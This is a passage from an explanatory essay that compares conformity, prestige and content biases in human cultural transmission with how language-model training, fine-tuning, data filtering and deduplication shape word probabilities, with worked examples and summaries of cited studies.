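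Henrich and Henrich used prestige bias to help explain food taboos in Fiji, where pregnant women learn from relatives and respected "wise women" to avoid certain toxic sea creatures. Chellappoo argues that the two cases have the same structure, so the simpler explanation should cover both. Prestige bias adds something only if it leads people to copy in ways that sensible reasoning would not, such as automatically or when prestige is unrelated to skill. The later quiz results fit this argument fairly well, since players relied on prestige mainly when it was worth using.

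Chellappoo also objects to how experimenters define prestige. In the study of children, the "prestigious" woman was just the one bystanders watched. Prestige ordinarily involves respect and status, and many people admired Stephen Hawking without wanting to copy anything he did. Measuring prestige by attention assumes the link between the two that the theory is supposed to establish.

Chudek and colleagues partly answer the objection to the definition by stressing that they use "prestige" as a technical term for receiving more attention or voluntary deference from other learners. Their experiment can therefore show that attention affects copying, but not that status in the everyday sense does.

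Chellappoo accepts that copying without awareness would favour a genuine bias over reasoning as the explanation. The second study of children offers some evidence of such copying. When Chudek and colleagues asked whom the bystanders had looked at, only 22 of the 48 children picked one of the women, and only 12 of those were right, about as many as guessing would produce. The children may have noticed the cue and then forgotten it, but deliberate reasoning seems an unlikely explanation for what they did.

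The arrowhead experiment also fits poorly with the reasoning account. Participants gave viewing times about as much weight as real scores, even though the researchers had made the times up. Someone trying to score well should have relied on the scores. But the scores appeared only in the last of three rounds, so participants may have kept up a habit from the first two.

Another reply is that a copying bias need not be a mental mechanism. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan define bias statistically, as a systematic departure from choosing someone at random. By that definition, the woman in Cambridge shows a prestige bias however carefully she reasoned. Chellappoo anticipates this reply and says it gives up what made the theory distinctive, its account of how prestige evolved. That seems a fair criticism of the evolutionary claim, but it doesn't apply to the weighted formula, which describes who gets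 copied and not why. That description is enough to compare the formula with, say, a filter that favours some writers.

### Telling the rules apart by slope and shift

A test inferred from the formulas for conformity and prestige needs only the shares of the variants before and after copying. The same test can be applied to a language model's probabilities before and after a stage of training.

Let p_i be the share of variant i before copying and q_i the probability of adopting it. Conformity, as before, multiplies log-odds by the exponent a:

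log(q_i/q_j) = a · log(p_i/p_j).

Under prestige bias, a variant's total weight is the number of its users multiplied by their average weight, w_i. Dividing the formula for one variant by the formula for another cancels the total weight, and taking logarithms gives

log(q_i/q_j) = log(p_i/p_j) + log(w_i/w_j).

Conformity therefore changes the slope of the log-odds line, while prestige bias shifts individual points up or down by amounts that depend on who uses each variant, not on how common it is. Content bias shifts points according to the same equation, except that w_i is the appeal of the variant itself.

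In the soft-drink town, "coke" speakers have an average weight of 4.6 and "soda" speakers 1.18, so the odds of "coke" against "soda" rise by a factor of about 3.9, from 0.4 to 1.56. Under conformity, every pair of words would give the same exponent. Here, "soda" and "pop" give about 0.8, while "soda" and "coke" give about −0.5.

When learners shift toward a variant that prestigious people use, the cause could be either prestige or the variant's content. Researchers can separate the two by having the prestigious people use a different variant, as Chudek and colleagues did by varying which woman the bystanders watched. If learners then favor the new variant, the cause is prestige.

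The test has a more serious limit when better variants are also more common. Suppose that newcomers copy without any conformity, but the appeal of "soda", "pop" and "coke" to them is in the ratio 5:3:2, the same as the ratio of the words' shares. The adoption odds are then 25:9:4, exactly what a conformity exponent of 2 would produce, so no analysis of this town alone could separate the two explanations.

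Data from a second town could distinguish the two explanations if its residents used the same words in different proportions. Suppose that 20% say "soda", 30% "pop" and 50% "coke". An exponent of 2 would raise "coke" to 66%, while the fixed preference would lower it to about 34%, the same share as "soda".

Content bias often makes better variants more common. If two variants start equally common and a constant content bias multiplies the odds of the better one by m in each generation, those odds are m^t after t generations. One generation later they are m^(t + 1), which looks like conformity with an exponent of (t + 1)/t. Even if nobody conforms, the apparent exponent after four generations is 1.25.

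Two studies of monkeys show the difference this can make. Both used statistical models with an exponent on frequency and separate terms for other cues, so they could estimate slope and shift together. In *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning*, Canteloup, Cera and colleagues (2021) gave unshelled peanuts to two groups of wild vervet monkeys. The monkeys opened them in three ways, and the most successful way also became the most common. When the model included frequency as the only social cue, the estimated exponent was between 1.29 and 1.66, depending on age and sex. After the researchers added pay-off, the rank of the monkey being watched and other cues, it fell to between 1.04 and 1.26, with enough uncertainty that there may have been no conformity at all. Higher-ranking monkeys were also more successful, which made it hard to separate rank from pay-off.

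In the other study, the best technique started out rare. Barrett, McElreath and Perry (2017), in *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions*, gave a group of wild capuchins a fruit with a tough husk and stinging hairs. An immigrant male introduced the most efficient way of opening it, splitting the seam with the canine teeth, and this became the group's most common technique. A conformist group would have tended to suppress such a rare technique. The estimated exponent was 0.38, which indicates a mild preference for rare techniques, and the estimate of the pay-off term was positive but imprecise.

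## Why next-token training reproduces corpus frequencies

For pretraining, the slope-and-shift test compares how often each word follows a given context in the corpus with the probability the model gives that word. A model with the lowest possible loss would have a slope of 1 and no shifts, which is frequency matching. Real models deviate from this, but mostly not in the way a conformist learner would.

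### The loss is lowest when predictions match frequencies

Suppose that after the words "a can of", the corpus has "soda" 50% of the time, "pop" 30% and "coke" 20%. Let p_i be the frequency of word i and q_i the probability that the model gives it. Whenever word i comes next, the loss is −log₂ q_i bits, so the average loss is

L = −Σ_i p_i log₂ q_i.

Adding and subtracting Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i splits the loss into two parts:

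L = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i + Σ_i p_i log₂(p_i/q_i).

The first part is the *entropy* of the corpus frequencies, which measures how unpredictable the next word is. It depends only on the corpus, so training can't reduce it. The second part is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the extra loss from predicting q when the corpus frequencies are p.

The KL divergence is never negative. To prove this, use the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q_i/p_i gives

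Σ_i p_i ln(q_i/p_i) ≤ Σ_i p_i(q_i/p_i − 1) = Σ_i q_i − Σ_i p_i = 0.

The left-hand side is the negative of the KL divergence, with natural logarithms instead of base 2. The divergence is therefore at least zero, and equals zero only when q_i = p_i for every word.

If a model sharpens its predictions with a conformity exponent a, its loss is a times the entropy plus log₂ Σ_i p_i^a. The table compares several exponents with frequency matching. The last column gives the chance that a word sampled from the model matches the next word in the text.

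| Prediction | soda | pop | coke | Average loss (bits) | Chance of a correct draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency matching (a = 1) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.49 | 38% |
| a = 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 1.58 | 42% |
| a = 10 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% | 4.86 | 49.9% |
| Always "soda" | 100% | 0% | 0% | infinite | 50% |

Loss rises slightly with mild conformity and sharply with strong conformity. With a = 10, the model gives "coke" a probability of about one in ten thousand, so each "coke" in the corpus adds 13 bits of loss. Flattening the frequencies also raises the loss. Giving each word a probability of one third produces a loss of 1.58 bits, about the same as with a = 2.

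Training moves a model towards the minimum in small steps. The model computes a score for each word, then exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to the score of word i is proportional to q_i − p_i, so training lowers the scores of words that the model predicts too often and raises the scores of words that it predicts too rarely. If the model starts with the a = 2 predictions, q_i − p_i is +0.16 for "soda" and −0.09 for "coke". Training therefore lowers the score of "soda" and raises the score of "coke", which undoes the conformist bias.

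If developers instead scored a model only on whether its guess was right, the expected score would be Σ_i p_i q_i, the last column of the table. The best strategy would then be complete conformity, with all the probability on the most common word, and any sharpening would improve the score. Models that match frequencies do so because of the logarithm in the loss, which heavily penalizes ruling out something that people sometimes write.

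### Frequencies depend on the context

A corpus has a different set of frequencies for every context. If P(c) is the share of the corpus in which context c occurs, the total loss is

L = Σ_c P(c)[H(p_c) + KL(p_c‖q_c)],

where H is the entropy and the subscripts mark the frequencies and predictions for that context. A sufficiently flexible model can bring each KL term to zero separately, so the best model matches the frequencies within every context.

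Suppose half the text comes from a region where people write "soda", "pop" and "coke" 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. The other half comes from a region where the figures are 20%, 50% and 30%. The overall shares are still 50%, 30% and 20%. The lowest achievable loss is 1.49 bits for a model that ignores the region and 1.20 bits for one that uses it. Place names, spellings and mentions of a local team help identify the region, so training makes the model sensitive to them. The same model can then continue one person's post with "soda" and another's with "pop".

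Chatbots may use such information only weakly. In an experiment from *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), ChatGPT read definitions and supplied the words they defined, such as "flat" or "apartment". It gave American words 93% of the time when told that an American had written the definitions, and 91% when told that a British person had. The difference was tiny but statistically reliable. A base model continuing a British text would be a better test, because ChatGPT had already gone through preference tuning, and the researchers described the person it was talking to but didn't ask it to write in that person's voice.

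### The corpus counts tokens, not people

Dialect surveys usually count one answer per person. Burridge analysed survey data from about 100,000 people, of whom 41% said "soda", 17% "pop", 10% "coke" and 10% "soft drink". Pretraining instead weights each author by how much of their text is in the corpus, because every token adds to the loss.

If the 20 "coke" speakers in the soft-drink town write ten times as much as everyone else, they produce 200 of every 280 mentions, and a model that matches frequencies will give "coke" a probability of 71%. The extra writing shifts the model's prediction toward "coke", as in Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen's model of learners who count instances.

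Authors whose words are often copied also get more weight in training. Suppose each of the 100 residents writes one sentence, and a sentence by one "soda" speaker appears on 100 websites. "Soda" then accounts for 149 of 199 sentences, or 75%, unless developers remove the duplicates. The extra weight here depends on how many people chose to copy the author, which is one of the second-order cues to prestige. Training can give respected people more weight without any information about who is respected, because the corpus already contains more copies of their words. However, reposting is a poor measure of respect, since spammers also copy text in bulk.

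### An unbiased learner can inherit human biases

People also change the frequencies of words before anyone collects a corpus. Suppose the residents of the soft-drink town conform with an exponent of 2 and then write down what they say. The text will contain "soda", "pop" and "coke" in shares of 66%, 24% and 11%, and a model that matches frequencies will reproduce them. Someone who compared the model with the town's original shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would measure an exponent of 2 and might conclude that the model was conformist, although its exponent relative to its corpus is 1. Quotation and citation can introduce a prestige bias into the corpus in the same way.

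English speakers nearly always say "bread and butter" rather than "butter and bread". Pairs like these are called binomials, and the more frequent a binomial is in corpora, the more one-sided its order tends to be. In *Frequency-(in)dependent regularization in language production and cultural transmission*, Morgan and Levy (2020) asked how this could happen if individual speakers treat frequent and rare phrases alike. They simulated generations of speakers who learned their preferences from the previous generation's phrases and slightly overproduced whichever order was more common, with the same strength of bias for every phrase.

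When each generation produced a phrase only 10 times, learners had little evidence and relied on general expectations about word order, so the bias had little effect. With 100 or 200 productions, each generation passed on the effects of the bias to the next, and the preferences became extreme. The simulated preferences resembled those in a real corpus. A language model trained on such a corpus would produce "bread and butter" almost every time because the effects of a human bias had built up over generations, even if the model had no such bias.

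### How closely base models match

The proof assumes that a model can set its probabilities freely in each context and has access to the true next-token frequencies. In practice, most long contexts occur only once, so the model has to estimate these frequencies from similar contexts.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect good estimates anyway. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on questions where it puts 70% of its probability on one answer. Lowering that probability on all such questions would reduce the loss. If the adjustment is easy to learn, pretraining should already have made it. The argument holds even if the model hasn't reached the lowest possible loss, as long as no easy improvements are left.

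To test this, the researchers drew several answers to each question from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They grouped answers with the same meaning and treated the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models were well *calibrated*, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy, when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration became unreliable when models reasoned step by step before answering, or after they were tuned to follow instructions.

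However, calibration is a weaker condition than frequency matching. In the two-region example, a model that always gave "soda" a probability of 50% would be calibrated, because "soda" follows half the time overall, but that probability would be wrong in both regions.

Binomials allow a more direct comparison. In *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted how often each order of 75 concept pairs appeared in large corpora in each of eight languages. They then compared these proportions with the probabilities that six open models assigned to each order. The models usually favoured the more common order, but they predicted its proportion less accurately. In Indonesian and Turkish, many predictions favoured the right order but were far from the corpus proportion. The researchers' measure of distance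 rises whether a prediction is too one-sided or too even, so it can't identify conformity. The corpora may also have differed from the models' training data.

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided the second problem by using an artificial language whose true probabilities they knew. They trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. Then they trained new models on a million sentences of that output and compared the probabilities these models gave to 500,000 other sentences with the true ones.

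The new models gave these sentences too little probability, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error without removing it. The error made the odds of a common sentence against a rare one too high. Conformity would have the same effect, but it would move the missing probability to common sentences, and those didn't gain any. When the researchers scrambled sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing up to 30 tokens, the models gave the resulting nonsense too much probability. LeBrun and colleagues concluded that the models spread probability too evenly over possible strings. These models were small by current standards, but the result is a reason not to infer conformity from the loss of rare forms alone.

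Comparisons with people have found larger gaps. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) used 2,687 openings of English passages. About 40 people had continued each opening with one word. The paper defined the distance between two sets of answers as half the sum of the differences in each word's share, so 0 means identical shares and 1 means no words in common. Two halves of the human sample were 0.42 apart on average, because 20 people give a noisy estimate. GPT-2 was 0.64 from the human answers, and BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, was 0.61 away. The gap was largest where the context allowed many different next words.

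To interpret GPT-2's distance from human answers, Ilia and Aziz replaced some of its predictions with answers from people. They had to replace about 60% before the distances resembled those between human groups. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on passages from the same collection did not help.

Even so, a model could match its corpus perfectly and fail this test, because people guessing the next word may not guess in proportion to what writers write. They may all think of the same obvious word. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) found that language models' probabilities predict how long people take to read a word better than the frequencies of human guesses do, so human guesses are an imperfect standard even for human expectations.

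### Base models become too varied in long texts

Comparing the entropy of a model's output with its loss on human text can reveal whether the model is too narrow or too varied. If the model matches the corpus frequencies, the two are equal, at 1.49 bits in the soft-drink example. An exponent of 2 sharpens the frequencies, which lowers the entropy to 1.23 bits and raises the loss to 1.58. An exponent of 0.5 flattens them, giving an entropy of 1.56 and a loss of 1.51. Entropy below the loss therefore suggests sharpening, and entropy above it suggests flattening. Equal values don't prove that the model matches the corpus, because they would also be equal for a model that gave each of the three words a probability of one third.

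Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, made this comparison for base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, 5,000 stories and 5,000 solutions to programming problems. Its entropy was well above its loss on human text, and the gap grew as the text got longer. The loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly from one token to the next.

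The likely reason is that errors accumulate. During pretraining, a model always predicts the next token of a text that somebody wrote. When it generates text, it continues from its own earlier output. Sooner or later it draws a token it has rarely seen, and its next predictions become less certain, which makes another odd token more likely. Developers usually suppress this by excluding the least likely tokens during sampling.

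Larger models hardly reduced the problem for ordinary text. Cao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which a token derails the text if it appeared only once in training. In many kinds of text, the frequency of the item ranked r is roughly proportional to 1/r^α. After training on m tokens, the chance of producing a token seen only once is then proportional to

m^(1/α − 1).

A thousand times as much data would cut the chance to a tenth for code, where α was about 1.5, but would only halve it for stories, where α was about 1.1. New rare items keep appearing as the corpus grows. The measured errors shrank with model size at similar rates, though three datasets are too few to confirm the explanation.

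In long texts, base models tend to err in the opposite direction from conformity. Tuning models to follow instructions reversed this by lowering their entropy, and the largest tuned models ended up with too little. The tuning also raised the models' loss on human text.

### Supervised fine-tuning can err in both directions

Fine-tuning on demonstrations normally uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so with enough examples it should match the frequencies in the new data. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, studied what happens with fewer examples. They measured variety by the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt agree. For the soft-drink town, it is 0.38, and an exponent of 2 raises it to 0.50. The collision ratio is the model's value divided by the target's, here about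 1.3. A ratio above 1 means that the model's answers vary too little.

Skobelev and colleagues proved that the difference between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence, in natural-log units. With an exponent of 2, the divergence is 0.062, so the difference can't exceed 0.25, and it is actually 0.12. The divergence goes to zero as the loss approaches its minimum, so the model's variety must approach the target's.

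Before then, a model can err either way. Averaged over repeated training runs, the difference in collision probability is the sum of three terms:

variance + squared bias + 2 Σ_i p_i b_i,

where b_i is the average error in the probability of answer i. The first two can only make the model narrower. Variance has the same effect as drift. If learners estimate the shares of the three soft-drink words from ten observations each, they are right on average, but their mean collision probability is 0.44 instead of 0.38. The third term is negative if the model starts out giving common answers too little probability, and it can outweigh the other two.

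The first test used small models trained on artificial languages, with 100 models fitted at each of 100 sample sizes. Models that started from random settings were too varied with the least data and too narrow at most larger sample sizes. The second test used four instruction-tuned models, with two to four billion parameters, fine-tuned on answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth started close to 1, but its ratio rose to 2.2 on the US General Social Survey after a little fine-tuning. From about 3,000 examples onward, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey.

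The same four models also wrote programs for up to 2,647 coding problems. Before fine-tuning, two wrote more varied programs than people did and two wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level of variety.

These results make it unlikely that the cross-entropy loss itself causes narrow output. However, the collision ratio measures only variety, so it would still be exactly 1 if a model swapped the shares of "soda" and "coke".

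### People sometimes match frequencies and sometimes regularise

People face a similar task in artificial-language experiments, where they learn a small invented language in which two or more forms alternate unpredictably, and then produce their own sentences. *When Learners Surpass their Sources* (2014) describes both frequency matching and *frequency boosting*, a term from Elissa Newport and colleagues for using a form more often than the source did. Researchers call it *regularisation* when learners produce less variation than they observed.

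Hudson Kam and Newport (2005) found that adults roughly matched the frequencies of determiners (words like "the"), while children used determiners more consistently. Hudson Kam and Newport (2009) gave adults a language in which each noun appeared with its main determiner 60% of the time. According to *The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith, 2017), the adults used the main determiner about 70% of the time when two others shared the remaining 40%, and almost 90% of the time when 16 others shared it.

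The usual explanation is that adults regularise when a language has too many forms to remember, but a constant conformity exponent would produce much the same figures. With a = 1.5, the formula from Nakahashi and colleagues gives the main determiner a share of 72% against two rivals and 88% against sixteen, because the minority is split into smaller shares. For a choice between 60% and 40%, it gives only 65%, which would be hard to tell apart from frequency matching. The calculation assumes that learners used the rival determiners equally often, and the fit may be a coincidence. Still, learners could regularise more when there are more forms without changing their rule.

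*The evolution of frequency distributions* (Reali and Griffiths, 2009) showed that a bias can be almost invisible in one generation. Thirty students saw six objects ten times each, and each object had two names in some ratio between 0:10 and 5:5. On average, the students came close to matching these ratios. For example, when they had seen a name three times in ten, they used it 3.6 times, and when they had seen it once, they used it 0.9 times.

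The researchers then formed ten chains of five people, in which each person learned from the previous person's answers. By the fourth generation, everyone used a single name for each object. Drift would also have reduced the variation, but four generations of copying ten namings without bias should have left about two thirds of it on average. When another 50 people predicted coin flips in the same kind of chain, nine of the ten chains moved towards an even split. The regularisation therefore came from people's expectations about words, not from the use of chains alone.

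Ferdinand and colleagues separated the effect of language from that of memory load. They showed 512 people either names for objects or marbles from containers, with one or six objects or containers to follow, and measured how much less entropy their answers had than what they were shown. People who followed one container matched its frequencies. Entropy fell by 26% with six containers, 28% with one object, and 53% with six objects. Language and memory load seem to be separate causes whose effects add up.

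However, the majority form did not become more common on average in any of the four conditions, so this regularisation was not conformity. When people regularised, they settled on the minority form about a quarter of the time, especially if they had seen it early. This left the average shares almost unchanged while individuals lost variety, as happens in drift. People's estimates of the original frequencies also showed no bias towards regularity. They seem to have known the frequencies fairly well and regularised only when choosing what to produce.

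*It takes a village* (Kocab, Ziegler and Snedeker, 2019) examined the number of speakers, a feature that artificial languages usually lack. Adults learned an alien language with two word orders, one of which appeared in 71% of sentences. Over three generations, groups of about ten learned from the combined answers of the previous group.

| Main order in the input | Speakers | Sentences per speaker | Share of that order in the third generation |
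|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–object–verb | 1 | 28 | 75% |
| Object–subject–verb | 1 | 28 | 70% |
| Subject–object–verb | 4 | 7 | 97% |
| Object–subject–verb | 4 | 7 | 23% |
| Verb–subject–object | 4 | 7 | 29% |
| Subject–object–verb | 4 | 28 | 65% |
| Verb–subject–object | 4 | 28 | 63% |

People matched the frequencies when they heard 28 sentences from each speaker, whether there was one speaker or four. With only seven sentences from each of four speakers, they did not match the frequencies, but they did not always favor the majority order either. Subject–object–verb rose to 97% when it was the main order, while the other two main orders each fell to less than a third. Orders that begin with the subject are much more common in the world's languages, so the learners seem to have relied on a content bias when they had too little evidence about each speaker. The groups were small, and a result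 statistically indistinguishable from 71% does not prove exact matching.

*Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) tested two OpenAI models on a similar task, learning an artificial language from examples in a prompt. The regular marker, "-ka", made up about 76% of the markers in one version of the language and 59% in the other. The model o3-mini used it 76% and 57% of the time, close to both the input and the adults' rates in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o used it only 42% and 5% of the time. Children in the earlier experiment used it 92% and 17% of the time, so they mostly avoided the most common marker in the second version. The children may have tracked how many different nouns took "-ka" rather than how often they heard it. Both models had been tuned after pretraining, so the results show that tuned models can differ widely but provide little evidence about pretraining.

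### Whether limited capacity favours common forms

People seem to regularise more when they have more to keep track of, so a model with too few parameters for its corpus might do so too. More specifically, the cross-entropy loss should lead a model to average the frequencies of contexts it can't distinguish. Suppose a small model can't distinguish the two soft-drink regions, and 90% of the text now comes from the region that prefers "soda". Its best single prediction is the weighted average of the two regions' frequencies, which is 74% for "soda", 14% for "pop" and 12% for "coke".

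In the smaller region, where people write "pop" half the time and "soda" a fifth of the time, the model's output looks strongly biased towards the corpus-wide majority. But overall, the model produces "soda" 74% of the time, exactly its share of the corpus. A conformist learner with an exponent of 2 would produce it 94% of the time. Limited capacity can therefore replace a minority's usage with the majority's without making the majority form more common overall. Researchers need to measure frequencies both within rare contexts and across the corpus to distinguish this effect from conformity bias.

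The study of binomials by Yang and colleagues is consistent with this effect. In each of the three model families, the larger model came closer to the corpus proportions than the smaller one, although the improvement was slight in one family. The larger models may also have differed in other ways, such as their training data.

Capacity can't explain all the errors, and in two sets of experiments a shortage of training examples mattered more. LeBrun and colleagues trained models of the same type as the one that had generated the language. These models matched the probabilities of their training sentences almost perfectly, and made their errors on new sentences. In one of the artificial languages of Skobelev and colleagues, the small models had enough capacity to represent the true frequencies exactly, but with limited data their output could still be too varied or too narrow.

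## Whether data filtering acts like prestige bias

A model that matches frequencies matches those of the text it receives, and developers decide what that text is. They discard much of what they collect from the web and often repeat the parts they like best. Both practices give each document a weight: 0 for a discarded page, 1 for a page the model sees once and 3 for a page it sees three times. If document d has weight w_d and uses variant j n_dj times, the model with the lowest loss gives variant j the probability

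q_j = Σ_d w_d n_dj / Σ_k Σ_d w_d n_dk.

Data filtering fits the weighted-copying formula for prestige bias, with documents in place of residents. The main difference is that developers decide how much weight the model gives each document, whereas people with a prestige bias decide for themselves how much weight to give each person they copy.

Suppose a filter keeps 40% of the pages that say "soda" and 20% of the pages that say "pop" or "coke". The shares of "soda", "pop" and "coke" change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 67%, 20% and 13%. The odds of "soda" against each other word double, but the odds of "pop" against "coke" stay at 3 to 2. Conformity would have raised those odds too. The filter therefore causes a shift, not a change of slope, even though the most common word gained.

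Filtering can also change a model's default wording without changing what it should write in a particular context. If a filter mostly keeps pages from a region that prefers "soda", the word's overall share rises. A model that recognises text from another region should still predict that region's frequencies, although with fewer examples to learn from. The filter changes the frequencies within a region only if it favours some of that region's writers over others.

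A filter that weights text by other people's regard for the writer resembles prestige bias, one that uses the writer's results resembles success bias, and one that uses the text itself resembles content bias.

### Filtering by readers' votes

WebText, the corpus OpenAI built for GPT-2, is a clear early example of filtering by a prestige cue. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Upvotes are a second-order cue because they record how other readers responded to a page.

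The resulting corpus came mostly from a small share of websites. In OpenWebText, an open copy of WebText, 1% of the 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the Guardian supplied the most. Reddit users, whose votes selected the pages, were also disproportionately male and young. In 2016, 71% were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29.

Even so, this filter only loosely resembles prestige bias. Reddit users voted on posts, not their authors, and may have done so because they liked the topic or because the headline infuriated them. Unlike novices choosing a hunter to follow, they often had no reason to judge skill. The threshold also gave a page with three votes the same weight as one with three thousand.

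### Filtering by resemblance to trusted texts

For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish reference texts from random web pages. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description, using books, Wikipedia and OpenWebText as the reference texts. The classifier counts short sequences of words and gives each page a probability of being "high quality". Their version classified held-out text correctly about 92% of the time.

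The classifier receives only the text, so the same page gets the same score whoever wrote it. Prestige matters only when developers choose the reference texts. The filter then favours whatever wording distinguishes those texts from the rest of the web. An unknown writer who sounds like an encyclopedia may therefore score higher than a celebrated writer who doesn't. This is content bias, although the preferred content comes from sources that developers respect.

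Gururangan and colleagues tested whose writing the filter favoured by scoring 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and sports articles scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5.

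The researchers then compared the average scores of 968 schools. Each of the following went with a score about 1 point higher, with the other factors held constant:

- an urban population larger by 14 percentage points
- a share of college-educated adults larger by 17 percentage points
- median home values twice as high
- four times as many students

These effects are small individually, but they add up. According to the fitted coefficients, a school in a fully urban county, where 60% of nearby adults have degrees and homes cost $800,000, would score about 12 points higher than a school of the same size in a fully rural county where 20% have degrees and homes cost $100,000. But the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and the effect on an actual corpus also depends on where developers set the cutoff.

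If the scores tracked reliability or skill, the filter might still do what prestige bias is supposed to do. Gururangan and colleagues found little sign of this:

- Articles from news outlets with high and low factuality ratings had indistinguishable distributions of scores.
- Across 12,100 essays from an English proficiency test, the filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (r = 0.12). The question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored about 70 points higher than essays on whether to travel in a group.
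- Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than fiction and non-fiction. They even scored lower than fan fiction.

The Pulitzer result fits the comparison with prestige bias especially poorly. Pulitzer winners have about as much literary prestige as American writers can get, yet the filter scored many of them lower because of their genre.

*Data Caricatures* (2025) evaluated how 16 filters, including classifiers like GPT-3's and methods that ask a language model to judge quality, treat African American Language. It used a classifier to flag texts in this variety in C4, a widely used web corpus, and a larger proportion of the flagged texts were genuine before filtering than after. The classifier was unreliable, though, and annotators judged many of the flagged texts to be in other varieties of English. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that many harmful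 sentences remained after quality filtering, so a high quality score is poor evidence of harmlessness as well as of accuracy.

### What recent open corpora do

Developers of open models now rely heavily on classifiers trained for a narrower purpose. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model rated more than 400,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small regression model then learned to predict those ratings (Fan, Hashemi et al., *Beyond URLs*, 2025). Only pages that scored at least 3 went into the corpus. DCLM-Baseline, another common source, was filtered with simple rules, deduplication and a fast text classifier.

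*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a corpus of about 450 billion tokens that draws on both collections. Keeping only pages with an educational score of at least 3 retained roughly 25% of one of them. The developers didn't remove pages that appeared in both, so a page that both classifiers selected could enter the corpus twice and get double weight.

The reference texts have also changed. For a filter that works across languages, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) used exam questions, instructions with answers, and conversations between people and GPT-4 as examples of good text, and random web pages as examples of bad text. The good examples resemble the tasks that a model will later have to do, and nobody chose them because their authors were admired.

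Success bias better describes how developers choose between filters. They train small models on differently filtered text and keep the filter whose model scores best. But they are measuring the model's success, and the writers whose pages pass the filter need not have been successful at anything.

Filters of this kind improve benchmark scores, with diminishing returns. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) found that a model with 1.6 billion parameters did better on average when trained on DCLM than on RefinedWeb, the larger collection from which a classifier had selected DCLM's text. When they applied the same classifier again to a pool of DCLM text and kept the top 70%, the average score over ten tests rose only from 55.7 to 56.0. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference may be noise.

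The improvement may come mostly from what a filter removes. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that classifier filtering works by discarding the worst text, not because the remaining text resembles the trusted examples. The classifiers also learned irrelevant features, and one gave higher scores to documents of a certain length until the researchers matched the lengths of its good and bad examples. These filters seem to be most useful for excluding bad text, while prestige bias is a tendency to choose particular people to copy.

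Strongly preferring one kind of good text can also reduce variety. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) found that DCLM's classifier probably favours prose over code. The best overall results came from combining the filtered web text with code selected for diversity.

Developers can vary how often the model sees each document instead of applying a single cutoff. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, found that repeating higher-scoring text more often consistently beat using a single cutoff in tests with one-billion-parameter models. The team set the balance between topics separately, which matters because a quality filter can change that balance unintentionally, as the scores for food and election articles suggest.

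Graded repetition is closer to the original weighted formula, in which every resident has some influence and respected residents have more. A hard cutoff is like a newcomer who ignores most of the residents.

### Deduplication

Removing duplicates has the opposite effect to counting votes, because it takes away the extra weight a text gains when other websites copy it.

Deduplication can reduce the slope on a log-odds scale. Suppose everyone in the soft-drink town posts the same sentence, changing only the name of the drink. The corpus contains 50 posts with "soda", 30 with "pop" and 20 with "coke". Exact deduplication keeps one of each, so every word has a share of one third, the same result as a conformity exponent of 0.

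Real documents rarely differ in only one word. If 50 people write 50 different posts about soda, deduplication keeps all of them. It therefore reduces the majority view's share of the corpus only where people express that view in the same words, as in slogans, famous quotations and syndicated news stories. It also does not give each person equal weight, because someone who writes ten different posts still counts ten times.

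*K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, describes an intermediate approach. The developers first removed duplicates, then gave the remaining documents extra weight based on how many copies had existed.

| Copies found on the web | Weight in the raw corpus | Weight after full deduplication | Weight in K2-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 8 |
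| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 10 |

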